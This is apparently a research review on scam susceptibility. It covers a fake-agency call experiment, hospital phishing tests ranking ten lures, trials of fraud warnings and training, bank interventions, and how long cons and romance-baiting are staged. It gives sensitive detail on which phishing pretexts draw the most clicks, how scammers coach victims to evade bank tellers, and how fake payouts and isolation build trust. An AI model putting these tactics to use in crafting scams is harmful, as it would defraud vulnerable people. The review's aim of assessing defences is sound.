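| | No response | Sceptical | Unsuspicious |
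| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
| Average cognition (standardised score) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy (share of answers correct) | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Loneliness (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Reported an earlier fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

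Nearly three-quarters of the unsuspicious group gave personal information. That is 12% of everyone the researchers contacted, and about 38% of the 203 people who spoke to the agent. Close to 5% of the whole sample gave the Social Security digits. Yu and colleagues think real scammers would do better because, unlike this agent, they name real agencies and pressure people.

A perfect persuader would have gotten information from everyone who spoke to the agent, raising the share from 12% to 31.5%, a factor of 2.6. The other 441 people never heard the agent speak. Some would presumably have answered eventually, since the first round of calls reached 125 people and the second reached 61 more, but calling again requires no persuasive skill.

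People with dementia were less likely than the others to speak to the agent, but much more likely to go along with the agent once they did. Of the 82 people with dementia, 19 (23%) spoke to the agent, and 15 of those 19 (79%) were unsuspicious. Of the other 562, 184 (33%) spoke to the agent, and 91 of those 184 (49%) were unsuspicious. These differences almost cancel out, since 18% of people with dementia and 16% of the rest ended up in the unsuspicious group. A survey that only counted victims would have found hardly any effect of dementia, which may be one reason why surveys disagree about cognition.

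*Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021), a small Japanese study, points the same way. The researchers gave a questionnaire about scams to 50 older people with cognitive decline and 51 without. Among those with decline, people with milder decline had higher vulnerability scores. The researchers suggest that people with more severe decline find it hard to understand the scam at all. The evidence is weak because answers to the original nine questions were barely related to one another.

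When Yu and colleagues left out the people with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. The unsuspicious group still had the worst scam awareness scores.

Loneliness made no difference, although it was one of the best predictors in the surveys. A short call from an official offers a lonely person very little, so loneliness may matter more in scams that provide company or go on for months. Trust and depression made no difference either. The unsuspicious group had not reported more fraud in the past. If anything, they had reported less, as we would expect if the people who are easiest to deceive often fail to notice that they have been deceived.

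### Ten lures and 19,789 employees

Phishing is the use of fake emails to get people to click on a link, open a file or reveal a password. Many employers send simulated phishing emails to their staff, which gives researchers plenty of data on how people respond to different lures. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed eight months of these emails at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one email a month in one of four randomly assigned sequences, and the four sequences drew on ten lures in total.

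| Pretext | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| New policy on vacation and sick leave | 30.8% |
| New dress code, with a warning of discipline | 27.7% |
| Speeding ticket, with a fine that will rise | 18.6% |
| Updated building evacuation plan | 10.3% |
| Document to review, in the style of DocuSign | 9.6% |
| Medical file shared by a doctor | 9.2% |
| Document shared by a stranger | 9.0% |
| Enrolment period for staff benefits | 7.6% |
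| Password stolen by hackers | 1.9% |
| Email account suspended | 1.8% |

The most effective lure got about 17 times as many clicks as the least effective, while training changed the click rate by less than two percentage points on average. All ten emails were stock templates from a single security company, so the difference is unlikely to be due to some having much better writers. The pretext seems to matter most. The two emails that warned of account trouble got the fewest clicks, perhaps because staff have seen so many like them, whereas every employee wants to read news about vacation.

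These results would have been hard to guess in advance. The vacation and benefits emails both claimed to be from human resources and both concerned what staff get from their employer, yet the vacation email got four times as many clicks. A scammer can find the best of the ten without guessing, by sending a few thousand emails of each kind and counting the clicks. Greater intelligence might produce a better lure than any of these, but even one that everybody clicked on would get only 3.2 times as many clicks as the vacation email.

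#### How much people differ

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and one person clicked every time. We can see how much people differ by comparing the number of repeat clickers with the number expected if every employee were equally likely to click on a given lure. The expected figures below are rough estimates for someone who received the eight most widely sent lures.

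| Number of clicks | Expected if all employees were equally prone | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 66% | 56% |
| At least 2 | 25% | 26% |
| At least 3 | 6% | 9.8% |
| At least 4 | 1% | 3.5% |

Employees do differ, since more of them than expected never clicked and more of them clicked many times. Based on these figures, the standard deviation of employees' underlying click rates is about 9 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the ten lures is also about 9 points. A typical difference between two employees is therefore about as large as a typical difference between two lures, though the gap between the best and worst lures is more striking.

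The lure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether a particular person clicks on a particular email, and stable differences between people account for about another 7%. The remaining 85% or so depends on other things, such as whether the person is in a hurry, or has just been driving too fast and so finds an email about a speeding ticket plausible.

Some of this remainder is the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which no persuader could remove. But some of it comes from how well the message matches the person's circumstances, and a persuader who knew those circumstances could exploit them. An AI system that had read someone's emails, for example, would know which message they were expecting. We can't tell from these data how large each part is.

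Even the 7% for stable differences between people may be too high as a measure of susceptibility. Ho and colleagues removed staff who never logged in during the study, but others may rarely read their email, and they would look resistant only because they had not seen the lure. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on phishing tests at another workplace, where new employees accounted for about 25% of the successful attempts at times when they made up less than 10% of staff. This makes a new employee at least three times as likely to be caught as a colleague. Being new is temporary, but it would look like a stable trait in a study lasting a few months.

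Persistence was also very effective. In the first month 9.7% of the hospital staff clicked, but by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough time could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* the share caught at least once was 35.5%. An attacker who needs only one employee to click doesn't need superhuman persuasion and could succeed with the dress code email.

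### Emotion and belief

Scammers often try to excite or frighten people, but victims' memories can't show whether the emotion made a difference. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* by randomly assigning which emotions to induce in 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40.

The participants played a computer game in which they won or lost money by pressing a key quickly enough. The researchers rigged the game so that one group began each round with a large loss and then won steadily, to applause. A second group began with a large win and then lost steadily, to booing. The third group played for little or nothing, without sounds. After each of the eight rounds, participants looked at an advertisement that the Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading, such as one for a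 car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They rated how much they believed it and how likely they would be to buy the product if money were not a concern.

Both kinds of emotion increased the intention to buy by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but neither made people significantly more likely to believe the advertisement. This suggests that emotion makes people want the product more, or think less about the drawbacks, rather than making the claims more convincing.

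These results cover only the 139 people whose reported mood changed as the researchers intended, and the effect was weaker in the full sample. The selection also undermines the random assignment, because it kept people who reacted strongly to the game in the two emotional groups but people who didn't in the calm group. Excitable people may be more tempted by advertisements whatever game they play, although Kircanski and colleagues found no differences at the start between the people they kept and those they left out.

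Even taken at face value, the emotional effect of the rigged game was only about as large as the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in vocabulary, a stable trait. Each extra point on a vocabulary test lowered the intention to buy by 0.11 points, and one standard deviation was about 4.5 points.

Another experiment also found that some people will consider acting on an offer they don't believe. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed 701 American adults online a letter announcing that they had won $500,000 and should call a number to claim it. About 75% recognised the letter as a scam, but 43% were still willing to consider calling. Some participants must have thought the letter was probably fake but still worth a phone call, much as people buy lottery tickets they expect to lose.

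Willingness to call depended far more on how beneficial people thought the offer was (a standardised coefficient of 0.74) than on how risky they thought it was (−0.41). The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because saying that an offer is very beneficial is close to saying that you would take it up. Still, a scammer can evidently succeed by offering a large prize and asking for a small first step, without convincing people that the story is true.

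### Age and the type of appeal

Simulations can also test older and younger people on the same scams. The results are still mixed, as *Spot the Scam* (2026) says of the literature in general, but they provide little evidence that age alone makes people much easier to deceive.

One influential theory does predict an age difference for some types of appeal. Psychologists have found that people pay more attention to positive information and less to negative information as they get older. If so, older people should be especially vulnerable to scams that promise something good, and should overlook the risks. Kircanski and colleagues therefore expected excitement to have its largest effect on older participants, but it affected the two age groups about equally, and older people reacted to excitement and frustration in much the same way. The older group was about half a point more willing to buy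 overall, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for mental speed and memory.

*Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, 2021) tested the same theory with pandemic-themed appeals. The 210 adult participants saw an email claiming to be from the World Health Organization, a text message warning of exposure to the virus, an advertisement for a silver-based remedy, an announcement of a miracle vaccine, and a genuine advertisement for face masks. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to act was 1.9 among people aged 18 to 40, 2.2 among those aged 41 to 64, and 1.7 among those aged 65 to 84. These differences were not statistically significant. The oldest group saw fewer benefits in the offers than either younger group, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

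Older people may still be more trusting in some situations without losing more money. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, participants judged emotional pleas, some of them made by murderers. Older adults were more inclined than young adults to believe the pleas, and people who believed more gave more money to the murderers. Yet the two age groups gave similar amounts, about $31. Some other factor must have reduced the older group's giving or increased the younger group's, but the researchers did not measure it.

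### The Rush susceptibility scale

Simulated scams are expensive and require researchers to deceive people. A short questionnaire would be more convenient if it could predict who complies. The best known is a five-item scale developed at Rush University. People rate how far they agree with each of five statements, from 1 to 7. Three are about phone calls: feeling obliged to answer every call, finding it hard to hang up on strangers, and listening to telemarketers. The other two are that offers which sound too good to be true usually are, and that con artists often target people over 65. The score is the average of the five answers, and a higher score means greater susceptibility.

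Scores on the scale do vary with cognition. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, studied 592 older people without dementia. After adjusting for age, sex and education, someone whose cognition was one standard deviation below average scored about 0.2 points higher, a modest effect of about a quarter of the scale's standard deviation. Han and colleagues also cite earlier work at Rush that linked higher scores to a greater chance of developing Alzheimer's disease.

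#### Black and White adults

The main purpose of the study was to compare 296 Black and 296 White participants, whom the researchers matched on age, sex, education and cognition. They expected Black adults to be more susceptible, because of the strain of discrimination and unequal access to resources. Instead, Black adults scored 0.25 points lower. Each additional year of age raised the score by 0.0155 points, so the gap is as large as the one between people who differ in age by

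0.25 ÷ 0.0155 ≈ 16 years

A difference of a quarter of a point is about 0.3 standard deviations. It sounds enormous when compared with the effect of age mainly because age affects the score so little.

Almost all of the gap comes from one of the five statements, about feeling obliged to answer the phone, on which White adults scored 1.2 points higher than Black adults. Divided among five items, that difference adds 0.24 points to the average score, slightly more than the whole unadjusted gap of 0.23. The other four differences were small and cancelled out. Han and colleagues therefore found that older Black adults are less inclined to answer calls from unknown numbers. They suggest that this is a form of vigilance, since scammers seem to target Black communities more heavily. This reluctance should protect people from telephone scams, but it doesn't show that they would be harder to persuade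 once they had picked up.

The evidence on behaviour is limited, but it does not support the idea that Black adults are less susceptible. The fake agency experiment included only 36 Black participants. Of these, 13 spoke to the agent (36%, compared with 31% of White participants) and nine were unsuspicious (25%, compared with 16%). Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the prize letter study, Black participants were somewhat more willing than others to call the number.

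#### Do the scores predict compliance?

In 2021 Han and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how well the scale predicted real victimisation. The fake agency experiment provides a partial answer, because its measure of "scam awareness" appears to be the same scale under another name. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, the unsuspicious group scored 0.31 points higher than the sceptical group (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.58). This is the fairest comparison because it leaves out differences in who answers the phone.

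So the scale predicts compliance, but only weakly. A difference of this size explains 3% to 4% of the variation in who was suspicious. If we picked one person at random from each group, the unsuspicious one would have the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The scale is better at predicting what people say they would do. In the prize letter study, its correlation with willingness to call was 0.34, or about 12% of the variation. But participants answered the questionnaire after reading the letter and stating their intentions. Someone who had just said they would call about the prize may have felt obliged to admit that they listen to telemarketers.

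Other measures of susceptibility can also correlate with all the expected risk factors and still be a poor guide to behaviour. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, had about 500 people aged 60 and over rate the credibility of six scam scenarios, including a fake investment and a sweepstakes. In their preliminary results, people with poorer cognition, lower financial literacy or more loneliness found the scams more credible. But loneliness had no relation to how people treated the caller in the fake-agency test.

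No questionnaire could predict very well who will fall for a given scam, because people are not very consistent from one scam to the next. In the hospital study, the correlation between clicking on one phishing email and clicking on another was only about 0.07, by the same rough calculation as before. Someone who falls for an email about vacation policy is therefore only slightly more likely than others to fall for one about a speeding ticket. For stated willingness to act on the COVID-19 scams, the correlation was at most about 0.33. People may be more consistent within one kind of scam, as the chronic victims of mail fraud suggest.

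### Small stakes and single contacts

Nobody lost money to any of these simulated scams. Clicking on a link or saying that one might call a number costs nothing, which probably makes people look more compliant than they are. Among participants in the prize letter study who had received a similar offer in real life, 14% said they had responded to it, far below the 43% who were willing to consider responding to the fake one. Some people will have forgotten or preferred not to say, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nolte and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which willingness to call fell when the letter asked for a fee.

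Testing people with a single contact biases the results in the other direction, because a real scammer who meets resistance can call again the next day with a different story. The agent in the fake agency experiment accepted a refusal. These experiments are much better evidence about the first few minutes of a scam than about the weeks of conversation in romance-baiting.

The participants are also unusual. The people in the fake agency experiment had volunteered for years of medical tests and were much older and better educated than most Americans. Online participants take surveys for money and may be quick to recognise a trick. The hospital staff are the best sample in this respect, because the emails went to everyone, whether or not they would have volunteered for research.

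None of these experiments varied the persuader's skill. They compared lures, moods and targets, but the fake agency's story stayed the same throughout and its agent had instructions not to push. Repeating the experiment with both experienced salespeople and novices as callers, while keeping the lure and targets the same, would show directly how much the caller's skill matters.

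## Trials of warnings, training and interruption

The simulated scams show how people respond when nobody interferes. Outside an experiment, the target may have read a warning about the scam, or a bank clerk may ask what the money is for. One test of the scaling claim is how much such warnings and questions help against human scammers.

### Warning people who have just paid

The best trial of warnings counted real payments by people who had already fallen for a scam. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), researchers worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which detains envelopes on their way to suspected scammers and returns them to the senders about three months later. The researchers copied the return addresses and randomly divided 2,857 households into three groups.

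According to the project's final report (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023, *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*), the control group got its own envelopes back with a "return to sender" sticker and no explanation. Another group also got a letter saying that inspectors had stopped a payment to a criminal operation and that other scammers might now have the household's address. The back of the letter showed the typical marks of a fake prize notice, such as invented seals and demands to act at once.

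The last group got the same letter, plus a brochure asking them to become "Fraud Fighters" by sending in advice for other people. Four more mailings followed at two-week intervals, including a thank-you card and a newspaper with stories from other victims. The researchers avoided calling the recipients victims, because earlier work suggested that the label could threaten their self-image and make the message backfire.

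The inspectors kept detaining envelopes for four months, and the researchers checked which households' addresses appeared again. They excluded addresses where mail had been returned as undeliverable, which left 2,253 addresses.

| Group | Households | Paid a scammer again within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Letter, brochure and four more mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

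The full campaign reduced repeat payment by five percentage points (p = 0.029), a relative reduction of 18%. Based on these counts, the true reduction could be about 1 to 10 points. The single letter's effect was small enough to be due to chance. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a relative reduction of 22% for the full campaign, but the counts in the final report support 18%.

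The campaign may have saved less money than this suggests. About three-quarters of the households also appeared in the scammers' old databases. Among these, the share who paid exactly once during the four months fell from 17.7% in the control group to 11.7% with the full campaign, while the share who paid twice or more was 13.9% in both groups. If people who paid three to five times averaged four payments, and those who paid more often averaged eight, the number of payments per household fell by only about 7%. This pattern is tentative, because Langton and colleagues found no significant difference in how the number of payments was distributed. It suggests that the warnings worked mainly on occasional payers rather than on the chronic victims who provide most of the scammers' revenue.

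Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The last mailing went out in early May 2023, and monitoring ended in late July, about two and a half months later. The researchers had planned to monitor payments for at least six months, but the contractor who monitored outgoing mail at JFK Airport left and the Inspection Service could not fill the position. Inspectors also catch only payments sent to addresses they know about, so some households that seemed to stop may have been paying someone else.

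Many people may not have taken in the warning at all. In the follow-up survey, only about a third of respondents in the two warned groups said they remembered the letter. (The report's text says about 60%, but in its table that is the share who did not remember it.)

### Training employees against phishing

Phishing training has had even smaller effects. In the hospital study, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw an error page if they were in the control group and a training page otherwise. The training was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

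Across the ten emails, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. After adjustment for the lure and other factors, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). It made almost no difference to the most effective lure, the vacation email, which 31.0% of untrained and 30.8% of trained employees clicked on. For one of the weakest, a warning about an account login, the rates were 3.4% and 1.1%. Training was not always less effective against stronger lures, though, since it reduced clicks on the dress code email by three percentage points.

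The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one and didn't finish. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful.

The hospital also required a longer security course every year. Ho and colleagues found that people who had just taken it did not click less than people who had taken it many months earlier. If the course worked and its effect faded, the more recent group should have clicked less. Ho and colleagues also cite studies in which training improved scores on security quizzes, but the gains disappeared within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

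An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant to phishing, and could even make them more susceptible. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But as Ho and colleagues summarise it, trained employees did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The training may help by reminding employees that phishing exists, rather than by teaching them to recognise it.

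### Knowing about scams in advance

People who choose to take part in a study pay more attention to lessons about fraud, and the immediate effects are much larger. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud, read the same information, or get no lesson. The lesson covered five fraud techniques, such as promising enormous returns and creating false urgency. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in several offers. Half of those who had a lesson got a reminder three months later in the other format.

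| Group | Willingness to invest in fraudulent offers, immediately | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Lesson and reminder | – | 5.2 |

Willingness to accept a genuine offer fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.5 with the text and 4.8 with the video, so the lesson did not simply put people off investing. After six months, about a quarter of the original effect remained among people who had received a reminder, and none among those who had not. At that point, every group was still more willing to invest in the fraudulent offers than in the genuine ones.

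The reminder made almost no difference to the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores. Those in this third who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the fraudulent offers than similar people who had no lesson. These results are based on stated intentions rather than payments. The fraudulent offers also used several techniques described in the lesson, which a scammer who knew its contents could avoid.

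In *Exposed to Scams*, 9% of people who had heard of the scam before lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. DeLiema and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is particularly helpful. But the two groups probably faced different scams. Fake tax calls may be better known than fake online shops, and a much smaller share of the people who report them lose money (3% against 47%). If 86% of the people who had heard of their scam were reporting tax calls and 14% fake online shops, while the split among the others was 30% to 70%, the loss rates would be 9% and 34% even if knowing about the scam protected nobody.

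Most respondents reported other types of scam, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who follow news about fraud may also be more cautious in general, and those who paid may prefer to think that nobody had warned them.

Knowing about scams seems to give people some protection. Burke and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by Scheibe and colleagues, who telephoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, these people were more resistant to telemarketing fraud, especially the scheme they had been warned about. This kind of protection is less useful against a persuader who can keep inventing new schemes.

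### Bank staff and coached customers

Some scams fail because someone else steps in. Of the people in *Exposed to Scams* who engaged with a scammer, 20% said that an organisation had tried to stop the scam, for example through a bank teller or wire transfer employee. Of these, 51% avoided losing money, slightly below the 57% among all those who engaged. DeLiema and colleagues nonetheless call the result promising.

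This doesn't mean that bank tellers do harm, because they usually step in when someone is about to pay, whereas many of the others had broken off long before. The right comparison is with people who reached the counter and whom no teller tried to stop. If nearly all of those people paid, the tellers saved about half of the customers they spoke to, but if half would have changed their minds anyway, the tellers saved almost nobody. The survey doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

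The UK has a national scheme of this kind, the Banking Protocol, under which bank staff call the police when they suspect a scam. Surrey Police say it now covers telephone and online banking, and officers sometimes visit customers at home. According to Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme*, branch staff made 11,643 calls in 2022 and the scheme stopped £55.5 million of fraud, or about £4,800 per call. UK Finance's *£32 million of fraud stopped by finance industry and police* (2021) gives a higher average of £6,672 for the first half of 2021.

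These counts come from the banking industry and have no comparison group. They don't show how many customers would have changed their minds without the police, or how many paid the scammer later by another route. The UK's payments regulator, the PSR (2026), expected an independent evaluation of its policy on reimbursing victims of payment scams to finish by mid-2026. The policy gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, but evaluating it would not show whether a particular check or delay works.

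DeLiema and colleagues report that many scammers have scripts to prepare victims for these checks. They tell victims to speak to no one and coach them on how to answer a cashier's or teller's questions. The teller then has to judge a false story from a real customer who wants the payment to go through. If the teller asks the questions the scammer predicted, the victim may trust the scammer more.

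In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) cite cases in which bank employees failed to talk customers out of sending money to probable fraudsters. They suggest that victims may be too emotional to reason well, or unwilling to give up on money they have already paid. They also tested an AI tool that helps people recognise scam conversations, and found that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to it.

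Scammers coach victims on how to deal with bank tellers, which suggests that tellers are an obstacle. Scammers would have little reason to do this if victims never listened to tellers. But coaching takes little skill, because an operator can read the instructions from a script.

### Defences that do not rely on the victim's judgement

Warnings, phishing training and fraud education all require the target to see through the scam while the scammer is working to prevent it. So does a bank teller's advice, if the customer can ignore it. Detaining the mail can stop a payment even when the target still believes the scam. In the postal trial, even the control group got its detained payments back, including those from people who still firmly believed they had won a prize. The inspectors' list for the trial contained more than 26,000 return addresses from payments they had stopped over 17 months.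 The inspectors had to know the scammers' addresses and have someone at the airport to watch the mail, but their success did not depend on how persuasive the letters were.

Reports from colleagues can also protect someone who would have been fooled. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let a company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of work. If a few people recognise the email, the company can remove it before others open it. Reporting makes mass phishing harder, but it helps little against a message written for one person.

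The table shows why the difference matters, using the earlier model in which 5% of engaged people comply and a better persuader multiplies the odds of compliance. It compares a warning that halves those odds with a block that stops half of all payments, whatever the victim believes.

| Odds of compliance multiplied by | Lose money with no defence | With the warning | With the block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
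| 1 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| 100 | 84% | 72% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 96% | 49% |

Against an ordinary scammer, the warning and the block work about equally well. When the odds that someone pays are a hundred times higher, the warning saves about 12 in every 100 people who engage, and the block saves 42. When they are a thousand times higher, the warning saves only about two in 100, while the block still saves half of those who would have paid.

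This assumes that a better persuader can't get more payments past the block, which is true only if the victim can't get around it. A scammer may get the customer to lie to the teller, go to another bank or buy gift cards instead, and a better persuader would presumably succeed more often. Delaying a payment gives excitement or panic time to fade, but it may do little against romance-baiting, where the scammer has had the victim's trust for weeks and can keep talking to them during the delay. Requiring a second person to approve the payment is a stronger safeguard, provided that person checks the facts without relying on what the victim has told them.

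## How cons are built: case studies and scammers' accounts

Someone who checks the facts independently is a serious obstacle to a scam, so scammers running long cons control what there is to check. They surround the victim with fake businesses, fake bystanders and some real money, and much of the persuasion comes from what the victim sees. If most of the persuasion comes from this staging, a scam organisation can succeed with fairly ordinary talkers.

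Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in cons, including con men, trafficked workers and victims. They can describe in detail how a con works, but not how often it fails.

### The big con

*The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) describes how American confidence men took large sums from wealthy people in the early twentieth century. David Maurer, a linguist who studied criminal slang, got his material by talking to the con men. They distinguished the short con, which takes only the money the victim is carrying, from the big con, in which the victim goes home to get more.

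Maurer divides the big con into ten steps. The con men find a well-to-do person and look into his circumstances. One of them, the roper, gains his confidence and takes him to meet a partner, the insideman, who shows him a dishonest way to make a lot of money. They let him make a substantial profit, which they call the convincer. They work out exactly how much he will invest, send him home for it, and take it from him in the "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office. Finally, they get him out of the way quietly and make sure the police take no action.

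An early version, the fight store, shows how the steps fit together. The roper posed as the unhappy secretary of a millionaire who travelled with his own prizefighter and bet heavily on him. He told the victim he had paid the fighter to lose in the tenth round, but needed someone else to place his bet. The victim met the millionaire, saw a lot of cash, went home for his own money and bet it on the other fighter.

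In the sixth round, the millionaire's fighter hit his opponent over the heart. The opponent fell, blood came out of his mouth, and a "doctor" pronounced him dead. Prizefighting was illegal in most states, so everyone, including the victim of the con, hurried out of town to avoid arrest for manslaughter. The victim had lost his bet, apparently through an accident, and he had a strong reason never to mention the fight.

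The con men relied on this silence. According to Maurer, both they and police officials thought that about 90% of victims never complained. The police could not have counted people who never came to them, so the figure is at best the con men's impression. It is plausible, though, since few victims of modern fraud go to the authorities either, and the victims Maurer described would also have had to admit that they had meant to cheat someone.

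In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman gave another reason victims stay silent. He argued that the victim, or "mark", is angry about more than the money. By joining the scheme, the mark has committed himself to the belief that he is shrewd in business, and the loss proves him wrong. One of the con men may therefore stay behind to console him and help him accept what happened. The con man can let him rage until he calms down, or stall him so that the loss sinks in gradually. They may also reach an unspoken bargain, in which the mark goes quietly and nobody else learns that he failed.

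Goffman's essay is mostly about ordinary disappointments, such as losing a job or having a marriage proposal turned down, and he gives no figures on how often con men did this. But his idea would help explain why so many known victims deny in surveys that they were defrauded.

### Romance-baiting

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a modern long con. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal organisations house workers and often hold them by force. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

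They divide romance-baiting into three stages. In the first, which they call the hook, operators send large numbers of texts that seem to have reached the wrong number, or contact people through fake profiles on dating sites. The operators quickly find out each person's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply, keep expressing doubts or don't form an emotional connection.

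In the second stage, called the line, the operator writes to the victim every day for weeks or months as an invented person, usually rich, attractive and self-made. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The organisation chose this industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it and because it made the persona look financially independent. The operator gradually introduces investing as something the persona is good at and could teach.

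Once the victim trusts the persona, the operator hands the conversation to senior staff for the last stage, called the sinker. They get the victim to open an account on a fake investment platform, which shows early gains and often lets the victim withdraw real money. Then they press for larger and more urgent investments. If the victim tries to withdraw a large amount, the scammers freeze the account or demand invented fees. This continues until the victim runs out of money or gives up. In messages that Gressel and colleagues reproduce, a victim writes that he has deposited 80,000 in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency but can't afford the last 40,000, and then writes "hello?"

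| Task | Big con | Romance-baiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the target | Con men pick out a well-to-do person and investigate him | Mass texts and fake profiles, then questions about work, family and investments |
| Building trust | Friendship with the roper, then a meeting with the insideman | Weeks or months of daily messages from an invented person |
| The small win | A substantial profit on a first deal | Fake gains on screen, often with real withdrawals |
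| The large stake | The victim goes home for money and loses it in the big store | Pressure to invest more, then invented fees |
| Keeping the victim quiet | The victim's guilt and pride, a consoling con man, bribed officials | The scammers disappear |

The two kinds of con differ mainly in how they end. The con men worked with bribed officials in particular towns, so an angry victim could cause them trouble. Operators in a compound abroad, using false names, can stop replying. The invented fees resemble the stalling Goffman described, because they let the victim hope that the money isn't gone yet, but their main purpose is to get more money.

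Victims of romance-baiting also don't have to believe they are doing anything dishonest. Maurer repeats the con men's saying that you can't cheat an honest man, but this applies to the three big cons he describes rather than to fraud in general. Goffman points out that believing it also protects con men from remorse.

### What the staging does

The part of a scam that looks most skilful may matter little to its success. In three-card monte, a street game, players bet on which of three cards is the queen, and the dealer switches the cards by sleight of hand. But according to *Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011), the sleight of hand is the least important part of the scam. Most of the other players are accomplices, whose winnings make the game look beatable. If the victim bets on the right card, an accomplice bets more and the dealer takes the larger bet. An accomplice may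 also bend the corner of the winning card to make the victim think he can't lose. The dealer then moves the bend to another card. The victim can place only losing bets, however good his eyesight or judgement.

Staging a con used to be expensive. In his introduction to Maurer's book, the writer Luc Sante describes big stores with carpets, ashtrays and several dozen unemployed con men playing the customers. The equivalent in romance baiting is a copy of an investment platform, which costs far less. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that one with versions for laptop, tablet and phone sold online for a little over $200.

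An early payout persuades people by giving them evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a platform is genuine. They assume that a genuine platform would pay out a test withdrawal 95% of the time, and a fake one only 5% of the time. If the money arrives, they should now believe that the platform is genuine with probability

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

These numbers are invented. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption about fake platforms is wrong. Someone who knew that 90% of them pay out at first would only raise their estimate from 10% to 10.5%. So the small win can fool a careful and intelligent person who doesn't know how often fake platforms pay out, and it stops working once they learn this.

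Scammers can also use staging to keep victims away from people who might supply the missing fact. Operators move the conversation to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, where the dating site's safeguards can't reach it. One former operator described persuading targets to delete their dating apps as a sign of commitment, when the real reason was that the operators' own accounts on those apps would soon change. In the big con, the scheme's dishonesty helped isolate the victim, since he could hardly ask his lawyer about it.

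Speech still matters for starting the conversation, keeping it going for weeks and answering the victim's doubts. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that she had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised her caution and apologised for making her uncomfortable. Then he asked her to help manage his account instead, and began talking about moving to the same city and building a life together, and she gradually gave in. A fake website could not have done this by itself, but a script could well have covered each of these moves.

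### Why these methods work

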